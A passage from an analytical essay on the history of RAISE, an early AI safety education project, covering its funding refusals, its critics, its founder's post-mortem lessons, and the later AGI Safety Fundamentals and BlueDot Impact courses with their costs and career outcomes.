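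RAISE took this as encouragement to do that thinking for everyone. It decided it had been wrong from the beginning to assume that funders would take it seriously only if it produced something concrete. It had counted 30 organizations involved in AI safety, some unaware of one another, and it thought EA lacked a "management layer" to divide up the work and tell people what to do. It proposed to spend the next year becoming that layer for AI safety education. It would advise grantmakers, students and founders, help research organizations recruit, and write articles and wiki pages. It also wanted to hire one or two people, who would live for free at the EA Hotel with no promise of a salary.

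Some of the plan was sensible. RAISE wrote that with secure funding it would have spent the first six months interviewing organizations about what they looked for in employees, studying how existing researchers had entered the field, and learning what grantmakers thought. This work would have been useful in 2017, before the team filmed any lectures. But RAISE did not explain in the plan why it was well suited to advise funders when two had just turned it down.

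A commenter who said they were very likely the grantmaker in question replied that the plan misrepresented their views. They had recommended that the team try to work out for itself what has to happen for AI risk to go well, and said that telling other people what has to happen was "almost the exact opposite." One of their biggest concerns had been that RAISE was telling people what to learn far too early, before it understood the problems itself, and they thought consulting would make this worse. They quoted a warning from another discussion that coordination problems take as much specialist knowledge as technical ones, and that each failed attempt to rally people around a solution makes the next attempt harder.

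Alfrink's later account of what seems to be the same conversation is much closer to the grantmaker's. In the post-mortem, he wrote that they had answered his question by saying, roughly, that they agreed strongly with RAISE's vision but the core product wasn't coming together well enough to be worth continuing. They had also tentatively offered him a personal grant to step back and think hard about what AI safety needed, which he declined for career reasons. The June plan mentions neither the discouragement nor the offer. The team seems to have taken a criticism of its understanding as a criticism of its choice of project.

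Another commenter asked whether the grantmaker's advice was any better. They doubted that anyone, even people who had studied the question for years, knew what had to happen for AI risk to go well, and asked whether RAISE was supposed to solve it. The grantmaker said no, but that the team should mostly think about the question more than it had and learn from the best thinking of others. The grantmaker's main distinction was between being curious about a problem and trying to look as though one is working on it.

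The commenter objected that if the team's motives were the problem, it could just as easily try to look as though it was thinking about AI risk. That would be even harder to notice, because nothing happens in the short term to show whether a person's model of AI risk is any good. The commenter suggested giving the team concrete short-term projects instead.

This is a good objection, and the grantmaker did not answer it in the thread. A course's failures are at least visible, since students can get confused or give up, and a better trial could have measured what they learned. A year of private thinking offers fewer chances to discover a mistake, although it also costs less and risks misleading fewer beginners. The tentative grant would have been a cheap way to find out what Alfrink could do with the time.

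A third reader also found the plan unconvincing and thought the team should have sought more feedback before publishing it. The reader copied it into a shared document and commented throughout. RAISE then added a note at the top of the plan saying that it had received sizable criticism and was working on a revision. On 17 July, six weeks after publishing the plan, RAISE released its prerequisites curriculum with a notice that it had discontinued all its projects after reflecting on recent criticism.

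### The sceptics' reasons

In September, two months before the post-mortem, Chris Leong asked EA Forum readers what their doubts about RAISE had been (*Why were people skeptical about RAISE?*, 2019). He suggested a few possibilities, including that the field might grow too fast and that anyone able to contribute wouldn't need a course.

Habryka's doubts were about the team. Its members did not seem to have done any alignment research or to have the technical background they were trying to teach, and he thought this had led them to teach what was obvious instead of what was useful. He had a broadly positive impression of Alfrink and thought the project was promising, but he believed few people had the skills for it. Larks, who wrote an annual review of AI safety charities, had noted at the time that the team was inexperienced for such a difficult project and that its roadmap was poorly calibrated.

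RAISE's history supports this criticism, since its head of content was still learning the subject and the team never finished its first unit. Habryka managed the fund that had refused RAISE, so his answer adds little independent evidence to the grantmaker's comment in June. But Larks had reached a similar view, and Alfrink later admitted that he had started without much technical understanding of the field.

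Rohin Shah, who produced a newsletter summarizing alignment research, fully supported making it easier for newcomers to catch up, but he was less enthusiastic about courses in the mathematics they supposedly needed. Such courses already existed, and he thought mathematical thinking was extremely useful while mathematical knowledge mostly wasn't. Mathematical thinking in his sense includes being able to prove Pythagoras's theorem from first principles, rather than just knowing it. It also includes informal reasoning, such as working out that one extreme value shifts an average more than it shifts a median.

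This objection counts heavily against the prerequisites track, though less than it first appears, because students wrote proofs from early on. It hardly applies to the lessons on IRL and IDA, which explained alignment research directly, roughly as Shah's newsletter did. Shah had also supported the project, and Alfrink thanked him in the post-mortem as one of the people who had contributed most.

Peter McCluskey expected the most valuable contributions to come from people who ask questions nobody has thought of, and he thought the skills for that were hard to teach. He had the impression that RAISE aimed to produce typical MIRI researchers, when MIRI needed unusually good ones. Richard Ngo found this odd because he thought the typical MIRI researcher was already very good. McCluskey explained that he meant people who could pass for MIRI researchers but were unlikely to be more productive than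 the average one. He added that MIRI wouldn't hire RAISE's graduates if it was good at choosing between applicants.

McCluskey may be right that originality is hard to teach, but his argument would count against almost any introductory course. Even original researchers have to learn what others have done, and clear explanations would save them time. His argument is stronger against RAISE's hope of doubling the number of researchers, because on his view most of the new researchers would contribute little.

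According to the post-mortem, an insider had similarly told RAISE that AI safety needed to grow in quality more than in quantity. The insider said the field already had a lot of low-quality research, and that making a research-level understanding easier to reach would not solve that. This goes further than McCluskey's view, since poor research can do harm if experienced people have to spend time reading and correcting it. But a good explanation makes the subject easier to understand without lowering the standard for a good paper. A course could raise or lower the average quality of research depending on who takes it and what they do next, and RAISE had no data on either.

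### Why it closed

Leong had introduced his question by saying that RAISE shut down because its study showed no significant improvement. In the post-mortem, Alfrink gave different reasons for quitting: he was out of runway, he had come to think RAISE was less important than he had believed, and he was "quite tired". He described both refusals and the insider's argument but didn't mention the trial.

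The earlier documents also count against Leong's version. In June, RAISE blamed the poor result on the test and wrote that "other developments" had drawn its attention away from the course, but it still intended to continue in another form. The July notice mentioned only criticism. The trial may have contributed indirectly if the research organization saw the result before it ended its funding, but neither RAISE nor Alfrink reported this. The LTFF had probably already made its decision.

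Lack of money was a major reason for the closure, but not the only one. The EA Hotel, which had made the larger team affordable, was short of funds itself. The hotel's founder wrote in the comments on the EA Forum version of the LTFF's report, *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019), that insecure funding had prevented him from starting to hire a full-time manager. Alfrink, who was filling in as manager, was due to leave in a couple of months. But he also turned down the only offer of support he is known to have received after the refusals. The personal grant might have kept him working on what AI safety needed, though it would not have paid for the course.

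## Alfrink's lessons and the courses that came after

Alfrink addressed the lessons in the *RAISE post-mortem* to his former self and warned that other people's experience might differ. His first lesson was not to rely on volunteers, though he thought this would depend on the task and on people's incentives. RAISE's tasks were probably much of the problem, because a volunteer who skips a week of summarizing papers doesn't let down anyone in particular, and nobody may notice for a while.

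His second lesson was that a founder should start with capital, in which he included a network, expertise in the subject, experience of running things and some proof of competence, as well as some savings. When he announced the project, he was a bachelor's student with 10 to 15 hours a week to spare. He knew perhaps twenty people in the Dutch rationalist community and had no dedicated co-founder or connections to funders. Looking back, he called the attempt "downright quixotic". The organizers of the first AI Safety Camp also lacked some of this capital, but they needed far less money and only a few months, while RAISE needed years of wages.

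He also advised founders to work out where the money will come from before they begin. He approved of doing some work first to prove themselves, but only up to a point. He wrote that a project that scrambles for money from month to month hasn't solved its funding problem, even if it never goes broke.

Another lesson was to consult insiders early. A fairly successful AI safety researcher had told Alfrink that an hour of advice is probably worth giving if it doubles the impact of someone's next 100 hours. If an hour of the researcher's time is worth ten of the newcomer's, the conversation is worthwhile on average as long as it has more than a one in ten chance of producing that doubling. RAISE did consult researchers, but mainly about which topics to cover. The more useful question was whether to make a course at all, and Alfrink seems to have discussed that with a funder only after the course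 was out.

Alfrink also admitted that he had been motivated by a need to feel personally relevant as well as by impact. He thought everyone has this need to some extent, and advised satisfying it separately, for instance by organizing meetups, which takes far fewer resources than founding a charity.

### The best years of a career

Alfrink's last lesson was a hypothesis that he said still needed checking against data. He guessed that the most impactful years of a career have 100 times the impact of its median year, because careers tend to progress exponentially. He didn't expect his own most impactful years to come before his forties, so he thought he might do better to spend his twenties finding ways to multiply what he could do later.

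He had originally written "average" instead of "median", and a commenter pointed out that this was impossible. If someone works for fifty years and has all their impact in two of them, each of those two years has 25 times the average. Even if all the impact fell in one year, that year would have only 50 times the average. The median in the same example is zero, because 48 of the 50 years have no impact, so the ratio is infinite. Another commenter found that quite plausible for most people. Alfrink corrected the word, said the 100 was a figure of speech, and hoped someone would research the real numbers.

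Taken literally, the factor of 100 requires very fast growth. If a person's impact rises at a constant rate for forty years, it must rise about 27 percent a year for the final year to reach 100 times the median year. Some careers may manage that, but the hypothesis doesn't specify which kind of preparation leads there. Two years of running RAISE might count as preparation as much as anything else.

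Alfrink planned to spend the next five to ten years preparing for a possible new venture, and had just started work as a software developer at a Dutch governmental bank. One commenter warned him against overcorrecting, since it is hard to stay motivated for that long.

When a commenter asked why RAISE had seemed like a good idea, Alfrink said he had been naive about how much work a course takes. He had also visited Berkeley when people were talking about a new prediction that the singularity, the point at which AI progress runs away from human control or understanding, was only 15 years off. He felt he had to act at once. By 2019 he thought he had been "a little bit too impressed by the fad of the day". He added that the project was supposed to be small and that each step in expanding it had felt logical, but that he wasn't very good at knowing his true motivations.

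Fifteen years from 2017 is 2032. Someone in his twenties in 2019 turns forty in the 2030s, so if the prediction was roughly right, a plan to do one's best work after forty could easily come too late. Alfrink didn't discuss this. The prediction looks much less like a fad in 2026 than it did when he wrote the post-mortem.

### What he wanted from funders

Alfrink had published *EA is vetting constrained* under the pseudonym "EA person". He explained in the comments that he didn't want to put the projects he was associated with at risk by criticizing people who might fund them. There is little doubt that he wrote it, since the later list credits him and a comment from December 2021 contains the phrases "when I wrote it" and "back when I was doing RAISE".

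He argued there that funders lacked the capacity to assess new projects and instead funded established organizations, which needed money least. He would have been very surprised if every established organization did better work per extra dollar than every new one.

Someone who had made grants at Open Philanthropy thought this was partly right. Funders had already made some of the easiest grants, and each further one took more effort because the case might be confusing, the team inexperienced and in need of advice, or the project aimed at the wrong thing. Another commenter thought the scarcest resource was the time of senior experts, because a grantmaker often can't judge a new alignment project without asking one. A third replied that venture capitalists manage without being leading experts, largely by judging the founders. One reader of *EA is vetting constrained* observed that the amount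 of vetting needed depends on how high the standards are, and can range from none to more than anyone could supply.

RAISE itself is a poor example of the problem. In the 2021 comment, Alfrink recalled that near the end one person from Berkeley was funding the project and spent about an hour a month discussing with him whether it was still a good idea. The funder was probably the research organization that he had agreed not to name. When this funder, who had looked at RAISE most closely, stopped believing in it, the money stopped, and Alfrink wrote that this finally gave him the information he needed to quit. If funders had had more time for RAISE in 2018, they might have turned it down a year earlier, and he suggests that he would have been better off.

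He contrasted those talks with a recent rejection from the EA Meta Fund. He and his collaborators had given their application, which he called a bit wacky, a 20 percent chance of success, and the fund's email contained "~0.3 bits of information: 'No'". In information theory, an event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so less likely events carry more information. A refusal, at probability 0.8, carried about 0.32 bits. An acceptance would have carried 2.3 bits, but they wouldn't have learned what the fund wanted from either answer.

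Alfrink therefore proposed that funders treat grants like subscriptions. Individual grantmakers could approve a first grant on their own, generously but for a short period. They would talk to the applicant after each period and stop paying as soon as they lost faith in the project.

The monthly conversations are a good idea, but the short funding periods would recreate the constant fundraising that hampered RAISE. Alfrink himself wrote in his post-mortem that a project should have long periods without worrying about funding. A funder could get most of the benefit by keeping the conversations and promising, say, six months' notice before ending funding.

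### A course made of other people's writing

In November 2021 Alfrink added a note to the post-mortem about AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course run by the effective altruism group in Cambridge, England. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He asked why this course was succeeding when RAISE had not. "They're simply using existing materials instead of creating their own," he wrote. That made a course far easier to produce. He was surprised that this mattered more than money, time or senior staff, and "honestly perplexed" that neither he nor anyone around him had thought of it.

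The 2021 post *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* describes eight weeks of readings followed by a project. Dewi Erwan ran the program and Richard Ngo designed the curriculum. The organizers put participants with similar backgrounds into groups of four to six, and each group met a facilitator for an hour and a half every week to discuss the readings. The first half covered the reasons for worrying about AGI and the second half covered proposed solutions. The latest round at the time had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators.

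The subjects overlapped with RAISE's. Inverse reinforcement learning, which had taken up eight RAISE lessons, shared one week with three other techniques. Iterated distillation and amplification shared a different week with other material.

Alfrink also posted his note under the announcement. The reply was evidently from Ngo, whom Alfrink had thanked in the post-mortem as one of RAISE's main contributors. Ngo said he was also confused about why he hadn't suggested using existing texts when they talked about RAISE. His immediate reasons for using them were that other EA university programs worked that way and that he didn't have time to write much himself. He thought the deeper reason was that he had started from a specific group of people with a problem and made the simplest thing that would solve it. He had asked himself what would have helped him most when he was new.

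Alfrink's explanation accounts well for the speed. RAISE's volunteers spent months on a single lesson, when they could have given their list of corrigibility papers to a discussion group within a week.

But RAISE had also tried existing materials, in its textbook-based prerequisites track. The team produced this track much faster than the lectures, but it still didn't persuade funders.

Ngo was well placed to choose the readings. *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals Alignment*, an announcement for a later round, notes that he had been a research engineer on DeepMind's AGI safety team and then joined OpenAI. In his curriculum, he tells students to read only pages 10 to 15 of one paper and to stop a lecture on reinforcement learning at 36 minutes and 30 seconds. Someone still learning the subject would struggle to choose such precise excerpts. He also filled gaps with two pieces of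 his own, a short introduction to machine learning and a longer essay on AGI safety.

He also had more material to choose from. About two thirds of the core readings for the seven main weeks dated from 2019 or later, and only about a fifth from 2017 or before. Many were blog posts or summaries written for a wide audience. By then other people had done much of the distilling that RAISE set out to do in 2017, so Alfrink could not have used the same reading list, although a rougher one was available to him.

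The groups probably mattered at least as much as the readings, because a student who hadn't done the reading had to face five other people at the discussion. According to the organizers, about 71 percent of participants in the summer of 2021 attended at least three quarters of the discussions, whereas large open online courses often lose about four fifths of their students. The comparison favors the Cambridge course because it selected its participants, while anyone can enroll in an open course with little commitment. Still, RAISE had planned local study groups from early on but put its effort into lectures and exercises instead.

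A facilitator's job is also easier to fill than a content developer's. It took two to three hours a week for eight weeks. For the round starting in January 2022, the organizers didn't have to rely on goodwill because they offered $1,000, or roughly $40 to $60 an hour.

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports 450 applications for that year's course, 342 offers and a cost of about £440 per student. The total comes to around £150,000, well over twice the $60,000 that RAISE had set as its combined target for a year. The course was expensive to run even though it used existing readings, which undercuts Alfrink's view that funding was a minor part of the answer.

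A course written from scratch can also work if the right people write it. *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team* (Vika and Shah, 2025) announced an introduction by Google DeepMind's alignment researchers. Rohin Shah had earlier supported RAISE. The course was short and its makers worked on the subject for a living, so they avoided two of RAISE's main difficulties. This suggests that writing new material was a mistake for RAISE's team in particular.

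### From 150 participants to 10,000

BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit founded in 2022, grew out of the Cambridge course. According to its *About us* page in late 2026, it had trained more than 10,000 people, including those on its courses in AI governance and biosecurity. It had 20 staff and had raised $71 million, most of it well after the first course had proved popular, including $5 million in 2024 and $25 million in 2025.

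The format has changed little. BlueDot Impact describes two to three hours of reading a week and a two-hour discussion among about eight people. Others have adapted the format, including the student group MIT AI Alignment, whose *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group with small weekly sections and no work outside them.

Cautious people need an income as well as a course, so BlueDot Impact also offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs and move into the field. Alfrink's 2018 idea of a campus with free lodging had a similar aim.

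The benefit of the teaching is harder to judge. In 2021, participants rated their likelihood of recommending the course at 8.5 out of 10. They put their chance of pursuing a career in AI safety at 68 percent, up from 57.5 percent before the course, but the organizers asked for both percentages afterward, when people might misremember how keen they had been. Only 83 of the 168 participants answered, and those who had lost interest were presumably less likely to do so.

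Career records are better evidence. Of the people on the 2022 course, 18 were working on AI safety when it began. Two years later, 123 were doing so roughly full time, over a third of the cohort. BlueDot estimated from their earlier plans and survey answers that 20 of them would not have been in the field without the course. If that is right, each additional person cost about £7,500. The estimate depends heavily on what people said they would otherwise have done, and the field was growing quickly in those years.

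The 2022 rate can't hold for everyone BlueDot has taught since. In an October 2026 interview published by BlueDot Impact, Erwan estimated that two to three thousand people work full time on making AI go well. Even if all of them had taken a BlueDot course, about 7,000 of its 10,000 students would be doing something else. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* page says only that hundreds now work on it. This isn't a sign of failure, since many students are recent and some came for biosecurity, but the number of people trained is a poor guide to how many change careers.

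Careers also don't show whether the graduates' research is good, which concerned the insider who told RAISE that the field needed quality more than quantity. To find out, somebody would have to read their papers alongside those of similar people who didn't take the course. The 108 applicants who received no offer in 2022 would be a reasonable place to find such people, especially among those who only just missed out.
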